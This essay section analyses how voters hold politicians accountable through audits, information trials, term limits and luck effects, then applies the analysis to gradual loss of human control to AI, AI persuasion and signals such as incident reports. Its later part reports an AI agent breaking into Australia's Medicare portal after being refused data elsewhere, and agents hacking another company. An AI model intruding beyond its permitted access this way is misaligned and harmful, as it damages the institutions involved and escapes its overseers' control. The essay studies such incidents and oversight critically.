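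On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected than those audited afterwards. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the average combines gains for honest mayors with losses for corrupt ones. Among mayors audited before the election, 53 percent of those with no violations were re-elected, compared with about 20 percent of those with three. Among mayors audited afterwards, the rate stayed near 40 percent however many violations the auditors later found, which suggests that voters had known little about the violations.

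The preferred estimate of Ferraz and Finan gives these effects of publishing an audit before the vote:

| Violations reported | Change in the mayor's chance of re-election |
|---|---|
| 0 | +7 points |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 points |
| 3 | −14 points |

Voters seem to have expected about one violation, and they rewarded mayors who had fewer and punished those who had more. Local radio strengthened both responses. In municipalities with one station, mayors lost 11 points after a report of two violations, and where there was local radio they gained 17 after a clean report.

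The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The preferred estimate leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations and is significant only at the 10 percent level. When those municipalities are included, the estimated loss per violation falls from 7 points to 3.8 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Ferraz and Finan had no direct evidence that voters had heard about the audits, though press reports describe candidates using them. In one small city, the challenger showed the report on a large screen downtown and won by 200 votes.

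Even if voters respond this strongly, the audits gave mayors only a modest reason to be honest. By July 2005 the lotteries had reached 669 municipalities, about 13 percent of those eligible. If honesty improves an audited mayor's chance of re-election by 33 points, the raw gap between mayors with no violations and those with three, and unaudited mayors lose no votes for corruption, then a mayor who expects a 13 percent chance of an audit gains about 4 points from honesty. He would resist temptations worth up to about 4 percent of the value he places on re-election. More frequent audits would raise that figure in proportion.

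### Six trials with no average effect

Campaigners elsewhere have tried to inform voters more cheaply, with leaflets and text messages. Researchers had tested such campaigns in separate studies that were hard to compare, and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues therefore planned Metaketa I, a coordinated set of seven randomized trials in six countries, which they report in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019). They fixed their main analysis in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found. The trial in India could not go ahead. The other six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, produced 24,007 observations.

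Individual voters privately received a flyer, a text message or a video within the two months before an election. The subjects ranged from legislators' work in Benin to irregular municipal spending in Mexico. In most of the trials, researchers first asked voters what they believed about the politician, which let them tell whether the information would be good or bad news to each voter.

Neither good nor bad news had an effect on the incumbent's share of the vote that was distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points for good news (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2) and 0.4 points for bad news (−2.8 to 3.5). Dunning and colleagues then ran 18,886 variants of the analysis, and fewer than 1 percent showed a significant effect on vote choice for either kind of news.

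The trials analysed good and bad news separately, so this result cannot come from opposite effects cancelling out, as the effects on honest and corrupt mayors did in Brazil's audits. Voters had not already known the facts either, since the correlation between their beliefs about a politician's performance and the official measure was only 0.05.

The result rules out large average effects of these campaigns on votes, but not small ones that could change an incumbent's chance of winning. The trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in about five votes in every hundred. When a large electorate is evenly divided, a shift of two votes in a hundred can decide who wins, as it did in the earlier example with 10,000 voters.

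### Voters who understood and remembered

A voter may ignore a leaflet because he never reads it, doesn't believe it, doesn't care about its subject or prefers the incumbent anyway. Bhandari, Larreguy and Marshall (2020), in *Able and Mostly Willing*, tried to remove the first obstacle. Before Senegal's 2017 parliamentary elections, they sent trained interviewers to 450 villages to give voters aged 20 to 38 a leaflet and explain it in the local language, which took about five minutes. About 4,000 people took part.

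Villages were assigned at random to receive different leaflets or, in the control group, none. Some leaflets described what a deputy's job involves, some reported the current deputy's record, and some compared that record with a predecessor's. The record covered work in parliament and the projects and government transfers that had reached the district.

With the information, about 80 percent of people could say how many local projects their district had received, up from 8 percent. Most deputies had done better than voters expected, and voters who read about their deputy's record rated him about a third of a standard deviation higher overall. They also became 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him.

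A month after the leaflets, nearly everyone remembered receiving one. The effect on beliefs had halved but was still clear, while the effect on reported votes had disappeared. The leaflet that covered only the incumbent changed his reported support by −2.4 points, and the leaflet with the comparison changed it by +0.2 points, each with a standard error of about 2 points.

People who had voted at the previous election were more responsive. Among them, the comparison leaflet helped deputies with better local records more, and each additional standard deviation in the record added about 8 points to the leaflet's effect. Official returns from 284 polling stations showed the same pattern, but weaker, at around 3 points. These findings are weaker evidence than the average result because Bhandari and colleagues had not planned the analysis of previous voters in advance, and the differences in record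 come from eight deputies in five districts.

In the version published in 2023, Bhandari and colleagues conclude that voters were "able and mostly willing" to use relevant information. The evidence is stronger for "able" than for "mostly willing". The comparison leaflet also raised the share of voters who paid to call or text a hotline and request contact with the winning deputy, from about 11 to 13 percent, although this estimate too is imprecise.

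### Why the results differ

Voters' prior beliefs explain part of the pattern. Brazilian voters who expected one violation had no reason to punish a mayor for one. In Mexico, precinct returns showed that publishing performance information helped incumbents on average, but less where it revealed more wrongdoing. Prior beliefs cannot explain the whole difference, because most of the Metaketa trials measured and accounted for them.

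A campaign's effect also depends on how many people take in its message. According to Bhandari and colleagues, people treated in the Metaketa trials were on average only 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to recall the information. If only those extra seven people in a hundred took the message in, and it moved their support by 20 points, total support would change by 1.4 points, too little for the trials to detect. But even in the Senegalese sample, where nearly everyone remembered the leaflet, the average effect on votes was close to zero.

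Unlike a private leaflet, a radio report lets listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too, and lets rival candidates build a campaign on it. Three of the Metaketa teams also tested public delivery. Their pooled results show a large effect for good news and none for bad, but one trial accounts for most of the good-news effect. A review by the IGC, a research centre that works on growth in developing countries, likewise concludes that the evidence is stronger for mass communication than for targeted campaigns.

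The Brazilian audits also had an advantage in timing. The government published some of them many months before the vote, so opponents had time to use them, whereas the Metaketa voters received their information at most two months before voting.

The source's credibility might matter, since Brazil's auditors were well-paid federal officials chosen by competitive examination. But people in the Metaketa trials who thought the source credible did not respond more, which gives this explanation little support. In one of the six trials, Brazilian voters received flyers on whether an independent auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts, and the flyers had no significant effect on votes. Official findings about corruption in Brazil therefore had different effects when they reached voters by flyer rather than through the media and an open campaign.

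The remaining explanation is that the information was not relevant to voters. In Senegal, 46 percent of voters said they most wanted a deputy who could win projects and transfers for their district. Voters responded to a deputy's record on those and, if anything, viewed him less favorably for being active in parliament. In Fiorina's theory, voters judge changes in their own welfare, but many campaigns have informed them about other things.

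### Politicians who know that voters will hear

We can learn only about voters from the trials in Senegal and in Metaketa I. When politicians chose their conduct, they did not know that anyone would publicize it, so they had no chance to behave better.

Humphreys and Weinstein (2012), in *Policing Politicians*, gave Ugandan members of parliament that chance. A local organization scored all 319 elected members on their work in plenary sessions, committees and constituencies. The average member attended 23 of 87 sitting days, and 40 never spoke in a plenary session. In December 2007, more than three years before the next election, the organization told members which 147 of them it had chosen by lot for a campaign to publicize their scores in their constituencies.

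It then held workshops of about 120 people each, and shortly before the 2011 election it handed out nearly 60,000 flyers near selected polling stations. In their preliminary analysis, Humphreys and Weinstein found no evidence that the chosen members worked harder or that the campaign changed their chances of re-election.

These two findings are consistent, since members whose re-election was not at risk had no electoral reason to change. The campaign also seems to have failed at its first step, informing voters. People in the chosen constituencies were more likely to have heard of the scorecard, but they knew no more about how their member had performed. Voters whom interviewers took through the scorecard in person changed their opinions, but only temporarily.

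Some members obstructed the campaign by telling local officials not to cooperate or sending police to stop a workshop, and the organization held only 119 of the 147 planned sets of workshops. The organization also published every member's scores in the capital, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional publicity at home and understates any effect of the scorecard itself. The scorecard deliberately left out money for local projects, which voters care a great deal about, to avoid encouraging members to raid the budget.

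Publicity may work only where politicians face competition. Grossman and Michelitch (2018), in *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections*, predicted that district politicians in Uganda would respond to early scorecards only where they had faced opposition before. As predicted, publicizing the scores improved politicians' work in competitive constituencies but not in the others. Voters have no way to act on what they learn if nobody is likely to challenge the incumbent.

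Brazil's audits also help test whether the prospect of re-election changes how mayors behave. Ferraz and Finan reported in 2011 that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less federal money than mayors in their last term. Because re-elected mayors may differ from first-term mayors, Ferraz and Finan also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. They attributed the difference mainly to the discipline of facing re-election.

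Seven years later, Eric Avis joined them in a study of municipalities that the lottery had picked more than once. They found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. Using a structural model, they attributed most of the reduction to fear of prosecution and other non-electoral penalties. Audits can therefore improve conduct without doing much to strengthen electoral control, so a fall in corruption after an audit is not by itself evidence that voters caused it.

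### Governors who cannot run again

Researchers can use term limits to study discipline without an information campaign. If elections discipline governors, those in their last term should perform worse than those who can run again. But last-term governors have already won re-election, which should make them better than average if elections select well, and this effect works in the opposite direction.

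Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, set out what the comparison measures in a state with a two-term limit:

average in first term − average in second term = discipline − pure selection + mimicking

Pure selection is the gain from re-electing more good governors. Mimicking is the loss when bad governors behave well in their first term, win re-election and then stop trying. A difference close to zero could therefore mean that elections have no effect, or that large effects cancel out.

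In a 2011 study, James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose used differences in American states' term limits to separate discipline from selection. To measure discipline, they compared first-term governors who could run again with those who could not, since neither group had yet faced re-election. To measure selection, they compared first-term and second-term governors who could not run again, since both groups had the same incentives. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under the governors who could run again in the first comparison and under the re-elected governors in the second, so both comparisons favoured elections. Aruoba and colleagues note that the study could not reject the hypothesis that the two effects were equal in size.

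States choose their own term limits, so a state that allows only one term may differ in other ways. Aruoba and colleagues instead compared first-term and second-term governors across 32 states, using approval ratings as the measure of performance, and found no significant difference. They then fitted a political agency model to the data. In the model, good governors always make an effort, while bad ones do so only to win re-election. Effort makes high performance more likely but does not guarantee it, and chance events unrelated to performance can also decide an election.

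They estimate that 52 percent of governors are good. The prospect of a second term leads 27 percent of the bad ones to make an effort in their first term, which raises the share of all first-term governors who do so by 13 percentage points. Voters' welfare is 4.2 percent higher than under a one-term limit. About two-thirds of that gain comes from discipline and the rest from selection.

These estimates also show why the simple comparison found no effect. Aruoba and colleagues report that discipline and selection would have effects of about the same size without mimicking, and that mimicking reduces the selection effect by about 30 percent. If the discipline effect is 1, the comparison gives roughly 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, less than a third of the true discipline effect.

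If voters could see effort perfectly, the share of bad governors who make an effort in their first term would rise from 27 to 42 percent, but welfare would rise by only 0.5 percent. The gain is small partly because bad governors who behave well become harder to identify, as in Besley's model, and partly because chance would still decide many elections. If voters could see effort and chance no longer decided elections, every bad governor who could run again would make an effort, and welfare would rise by 4.8 percent.

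The precision of these figures comes from the model, which allows only two kinds of governor and uses approval to measure how well voters are served. If approval partly reflects national prosperity or successful blame-shifting, some of the measured performance is luck or manipulation. But Alt and colleagues also found both effects using taxes, spending and growth, so the conclusion that elections discipline American governors to some degree does not depend on approval ratings.

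Politicians also respond to how long they will hold office. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied two occasions when the Argentine Congress randomly assigned terms of different lengths, and found that legislators with longer terms worked harder. Their explanation, as cited by Aruoba and colleagues, is that a longer term leaves more time to enjoy the returns to effort. The result is the opposite of what Barro's model predicts about longer terms, though Barro was concerned with how much politicians take, not how much work they put in.

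### Conduct and luck in experimental elections

All these incentives weaken if voters reward incumbents for good fortune. This is hard to prove in an ordinary election because nobody knows exactly how much of a result was luck. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) avoided this problem by using experimental games. Participants received payments from an "allocator" over a series of rounds, then decided whether to keep that allocator or take a new one. The researchers paid them according to how well they chose and told them that every round mattered equally.

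Participants made three mistakes:

- They gave recent rounds too much weight when they learned of the election close to the time of the vote.
- Those who won an unrelated lottery were more likely to keep the allocator, and those who lost were more likely to replace it.
- Rhetoric that drew their attention to recent performance made them rely on it more.

Real elections are more complicated than laboratory ones and give each voter less reason to think carefully, so people are unlikely to do better in them without help. If each voter wins or loses a separate lottery, though, the good and bad moods largely cancel out, like the independent errors in Aytimur and Bruns's model. The first and third mistakes are more serious because everyone experiences the same final year and hears the same speeches, so many voters err in the same direction.

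Comparisons can help voters allow for circumstances that politicians don't control. In Senegal, the leaflet that compared a deputy with his predecessor raised the deputy's rating more than the leaflet about the deputy alone, and the difference was still there a month later. The predecessor had faced the same geography and much the same poverty, so the comparison removes some of the effect of conditions that neither deputy caused. According to Bhandari and colleagues, earlier experiments that compared politicians across districts in the same period generally found little additional effect on voters' beliefs. This suggests that comparing unemployment across regions, as in the governor example, may not help voters much.

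Outside the laboratory, Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco reported in 2016 that commodity prices and American interest rates predicted the success of presidents in Latin American countries that export commodities and depend on foreign capital. These presidents control neither the prices nor the rates. Because such shocks are large and affect whole countries, they threaten voters' control over politicians more than the stranger cases that have dominated the debate.

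### Sharks and football

In July 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey. Achen and Bartels found that President Woodrow Wilson's vote share that November was about 3 percentage points lower in the state's beach counties than they would have expected from his earlier vote. They concluded that voters punish governments for misfortunes no government could have prevented.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged this in 2018. They collected records of every fatal shark attack in American history and county returns for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. They also applied the original method to places and years without any attacks, and it often produced effects just as large.

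Achen and Bartels replied that these tests took too little account of politics. The attacks of 1916 emptied seaside resorts in high season and led to calls for federal action, whereas a single death elsewhere would not have had such consequences. This is a fair objection to pooling all attacks, but it does not rebut the finding that the method often detects effects where there were no sharks. Even if the attacks reduced Wilson's support, one case is too little evidence for a general claim about voters.

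Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an election gained the incumbent party about 1.6 percentage points in the team's home county. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes replied in 2015 that the study's design was sound but its result had arisen by chance. They found that the apparent effect was larger in counties where people cared less about college football, and just as large in parts of the state far from the team. It was also as strong when the incumbent was not running. Professional football, which is more popular, had no effect.

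Healy, Malhotra and Mo answered that critics should consider all the evidence together. They had also surveyed basketball fans during the 2009 college tournament and found that unexpected wins raised approval of the president. The survey, like the lottery experiment, supports the idea that a good mood improves people's opinion of a politician. The claim that games change election results is much weaker, because a real effect of football should be strongest among people who follow it.

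Even proof that voters react to events outside a government's control would not show that they reason badly. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg pointed out in 2018 that a disaster can reveal something about the government. A flood shows voters whether the governor built sound defences and how well he organizes a rescue, so those who remove him afterwards may be responding to what they learned. This argument applies to floods and perhaps to shark attacks, but not to a lottery that participants knew to be irrelevant.

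### Harms spread over decades

Every test described here concerns conduct that an auditor, a voter or an economist could assess within a few years. None of the experiments tested how voters respond to harm that builds up slowly over many governments. The Brazilian auditors who reported before the 2004 election examined money transferred since 2001. The Senegalese leaflets covered one five-year term and the one before it, and the Ugandan scorecards covered a single parliament. American governors under a two-term limit can serve eight years.

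Such a test would be hard to design. In the earlier example of a loss of 0.1σ per term, good conduct raises the chance of re-election by at most about 4 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual significance level, researchers would need to compare about 2,450 incumbents who behaved well with 2,450 who behaved badly. Ferraz and Finan studied 373 mayors. National governments face an election only every four or five years, so no country has held enough elections to make the comparison.

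## Gradual loss of human control to AI as a case of weak signals

We have only the models as a guide to how voters would respond to a harm that builds up over decades. One hypothesised harm of this kind is gradual loss of control, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work that gave them that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize power suddenly. In its account, people can lose control without any AI system plotting against them, because companies, officials and consumers keep handing over a little more work to machines that do it better or more cheaply, and anyone who refuses loses out to competitors.

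### Why states serve their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think that elections are only part of the reason governments serve the public, and that a state's need for its people may matter more. A state needs people to work in its economy and administration, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Because people can refuse, even a dictator has to keep many of them willing to cooperate. Charles Tilly, whom they cite, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. Rulers who live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

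AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the state could tax the profits instead of people's wages. If AI systems ran surveillance and weapons, fewer police officers and soldiers could refuse an order. If they drafted and interpreted laws, officials would use their own judgment less. Citizens might still vote, but a government would lose little by ignoring them.

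Political agency models leave out this dependence. They assume that an incumbent who loses an election leaves office and that the winner takes charge, but they don't explain why. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, part of the reason is that governments can't function without their citizens.

Their paper argues from mechanisms and historical parallels. It does not measure how much influence people have already lost or estimate how fast they will lose the rest.

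### What the critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, makes a detailed case against the hypothesis. It argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest it for them. Governments can also tax whatever AI systems earn, and the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. The author therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. He thinks this kind of extreme concentration, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people did not intend), is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people intend.

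*Also very rough response*, a reply by one of the original paper's authors, argues that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in it. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and unnoticed, since one of them was beheaded.

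The critic's point about leaders is a good reason to doubt that all of humanity would lose control, but it matters less for elections, because voters lose control whether power passes to machines or to the few people who own them.

He also argues that people can respond to a slow risk as it emerges, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that speeds the process up but omit the resistance that would slow it down. English textile workers resisted by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which would let voters compare their country with others. He concedes that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

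People can resist or respond in time only if they notice what they are losing. This makes the dispute partly one about signals.

### Prosperity as a misleading signal

In Fiorina's account, voters need only notice changes in their own welfare. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence over the economy and the state shrinks. In a simplified projection in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Until wages collapsed, voters who judge governments by their own welfare would reward the ones that gave away the public's influence fastest.

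Suppose that handing work to AI quickly, rather than cautiously, raises welfare this term by half a standard deviation of the noise in what voters observe. If voters set their standard for re-election halfway between the two expected results, the fast government wins 60 percent of the time and the cautious one 40 percent, a gap of 20 percentage points. If better statistics halved the noise, the gap would grow to 38 points. More accurate information about welfare would therefore strengthen the incentive to hand over work quickly. Voters could protect their influence by removing governments that delivered good results, but this would also punish competence.

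This follows from the model if we assume that welfare and influence move in opposite directions, but they may not. If the critic is right that income will flow to a small group of owners, many voters might lose their wages early, and they would notice.

### Small losses with many causes

Even if voters could observe their influence directly, losing 0.1σ of it per term would create the slow-drift problem described earlier. Good conduct would raise a government's chance of re-election by only about 4 percentage points, and the total loss would take about 20 terms to become clear.

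Nobody knows how fast voters would really lose influence, but a faster loss would be easier to see. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks there is an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and he puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgment, but it suggests that a "gradual" process could be short. If voters lost 2σ of influence over 20 years instead of 80, they would lose 0.4σ in each four-year term. D would rise to about 0.16, and re-election would have to be worth about 6 times the temptation instead of 25, but voters would have only five elections in which to act.

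Each government is also only one cause of the loss. If its conduct accounts for a fifth of a 0.1σ decline, and companies and foreign governments account for the rest, good conduct improves the result by only 0.02σ. D is then about 0.008, and re-election would have to be worth about 125 times the temptation.

Kulveit and colleagues also assume that each government is responsible for only a small share of the outcome, because a country that restricts AI gives up wealth and power that its rivals may gain. The critic thinks so few states and companies lead in AI that they could agree on limits without much difficulty. Each leading government would then be responsible for more of the outcome, and its voters could hold it to account for whether it helped to reach an agreement.

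### Disagreement about what counts as control

Voters also need a common standard for judging loss of control, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the current discussion as "both diverse and divided". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that deciding whether people still have meaningful influence involves value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

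Suppose an AI system starts deciding disability claims. One voter might object that no person is responsible for the decision, while another might welcome a quick and consistent answer. The critic would not count every such transfer as a loss, because he argues that people are often selfish or incompetent and that handing decisions to reliable AI systems could give people more effective control over their circumstances.

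A government can exploit these differences. Jedlička imagines one political bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI and another of people displaced by AI. If the first bloc is large enough to win an election, a government can neglect the second, just as the governor could neglect one region out of three.

### AI systems that persuade voters

AI systems could also influence how voters interpret what they see. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the changes with those after a neutral chat.

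| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They were as persuasive as the AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, which cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

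In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study did not measure votes, and its participants were volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do with a campaign.

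How persuasion affects accountability depends on who uses it. In the earlier example of an election with 10,000 voters, a good governor could expect 52 percent of the vote and a bad one 48 percent. Suppose an AI campaign shifts 3 percentage points of the vote to one side, chosen by chance. A good governor then gets 55 or 49 percent, and a bad one gets 51 or 45. Each wins about half the time, so good conduct hardly improves a governor's chance of winning. A shift of 1 point would do little harm, and the effects would cancel out if both sides had equally persuasive systems.

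Persuasion would hide a loss of human control only if somebody used it for that purpose. The experiments show that AI systems can argue effectively for positions researchers assign them, but not that the systems choose to defend their own influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. If voters relied on a few such companies for political information, a government might capture those companies as easily as it could a small number of newspapers.

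### When voters cannot undo the harm

Even a perfect signal is useless if voters can't act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and, permanently, any realistic way to restore it. The standard models assume that neither loss can happen, since voters can always replace the government and its successor can always start afresh.

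In one earlier example from Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei's model, voters took an average of 57 terms to find a good politician they would keep. If each term carried a 1 percent chance of permanently losing control to AI, voters who needed 57 terms would have a 44 percent chance of losing control before finding one. Voters who needed 630 terms, as in the noisier example, would almost certainly lose it.

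Elections can also continue when they no longer decide much. If AI systems that no government could do without replaced the bureaucrat in Lodato and colleagues' model and won 95 percent of disagreements, a politician's choice would change the chance of a policy being adopted by only 5 percentage points. If elected politicians lost a twentieth of their original power each term, they would have none left after 20 terms. Voters would by then have clear evidence of the decline, but nobody they elected could do anything about it.

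The models show what happens if the loss is irreversible, but not why it would be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, so a later government might find nobody able to do the work without them. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter replied that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would solve the problem. But if the systems accepted correction only from the company that built them, voters might elect a new government that still couldn't change what the systems did.

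### A breach that became public

Some losses of control over AI are sudden. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending, and it obtained non-public files after another government website refused it access to data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses official emails and text messages to reconstruct much of what followed the breach.

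| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody | The agent entered the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It reviewed records of earlier training and tests |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | They read an email that OpenAI had sent the day before to a public inbox |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
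| 17 September | The office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | Services Australia briefed her advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | Gallagher's office and other officials contacted them |
| Late September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it |

Voters heard about the breach roughly three months after it happened. OpenAI had known for about four weeks before it told the government, and had been looking for such cases only because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

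The government moved quickly once the breach was public, accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November. The Express Tribune reported this under the headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). But the recommendation only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which adds that the government did not release the review's findings.

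Monitoring has improved too. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

The case supports the view that people respond to AI risks they can see. Ministers called the breach minor, but it led to a parliamentary hearing and plans for new laws within two months of the announcement. Voters also learned that their government had left an outdated portal online and had taken about 36 hours to notice a warning about it.

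But the email from OpenAI described a specific intrusion into a server. An agency that lets an AI system settle a few more claims each month has no such incident to report. Incident-reporting rules would therefore shorten the delay in cases like Medicare's, but they wouldn't reveal a slow transfer of decisions to machines.

Incumbents can also try to control when voters hear about an incident. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. But Albanese announced the breach within days of his office learning of it, so the delay for voters came mostly from OpenAI.

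### Judging platforms in advance

Voters can act before harm occurs by supporting a party that promises to limit how much governments and companies delegate to AI. There may be demand for such promises in Australia, where 44 percent of people surveyed in August 2026, before the breach became public, saw AI as a risk and 17 percent saw it as an opportunity (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

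Voters can also check whether a government has passed a law it promised. This signal has almost no noise, so D could be close to 1 if voters agreed on the law they wanted. The signal would then give a government a much stronger incentive than any measure of gradual decline.

It is hard to know which laws would preserve human influence, so voters may reward politicians for popular ones that do little. This gives politicians a reason to pander. For example, a ban on AI agents breaking into websites would be easy to support but wouldn't change how much people delegate to AI. Voting on candidates' platforms also requires the policy knowledge that retrospective voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

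### Substitute signals

Better measures of human control could help voters, whether they judge results or platforms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may cede authority before they detect subtle losses of control, and suggests long-term studies to look for such losses. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

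Some of these measures could be much less noisy than voters' impressions. Labour's share of American output has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice. The table compares this measure with several others.

| Signal | Who produces it | How someone could distort it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The company responsible | Reporting late or leaving out details | Sudden failures |
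| Outside audits | Auditors, using company records | Withholding records or choosing a lenient auditor | Whether a company follows the rules |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside a company | Restricting what they see or publish | How a company builds and tests AI |
| Share of research led by AI | The company itself | Changing the definition of "led" | Delegation within one company |
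| Labour's share of income | Government statisticians | Subsidising unnecessary jobs | One source of people's influence |

Illinois SB 315 uses outside audits, which resemble Brazil's audits of mayors in that a third party checks the records. The Brazilian auditors were looking for stolen money, and voters could remove a mayor who took it. But voters cannot remove an AI developer, so after an audit they would have to work out for themselves whether the government had been too lax with the company.

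Embedded evaluators could see problems that a company has not yet written down and that a later auditor might miss. They are useful to voters only if they can publish what they find without the company's permission. If there are only a few, they may also be easy to silence. Australia's planned regulator would evaluate AI models independently, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would make the evidence less dependent on companies, but the government would then be producing one of the signals voters use to judge it.

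Anthropic, another AI company, publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research its model leads. The company decides what counts as leading, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Anthropic might want a high number to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators. Even an accurate number would measure delegation, not loss of control. People can let a model lead most of the research and still choose its aims and stop it, or they can do much of the work themselves under instructions they no longer understand.

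Researchers can also look for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does with real chatbot conversations. It distinguishes disempowerment from deferring to the system, which need not be a problem. It also regards the disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. Such research could give an early warning, but it could miss people's loss of influence over the state if they remain independent in their own conversations.

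Even labour's share of income could mislead voters once governments knew that voters were watching it. A government could keep the figure up by paying people to do work that machines had made unnecessary. These workers would earn wages but have no leverage over the state, because it would lose nothing if they stopped working.

A more direct test is whether people can still do a task without AI. An agency could switch off its AI systems for a week chosen and supervised by an outside body, then publish how many claims its staff decided during that week.
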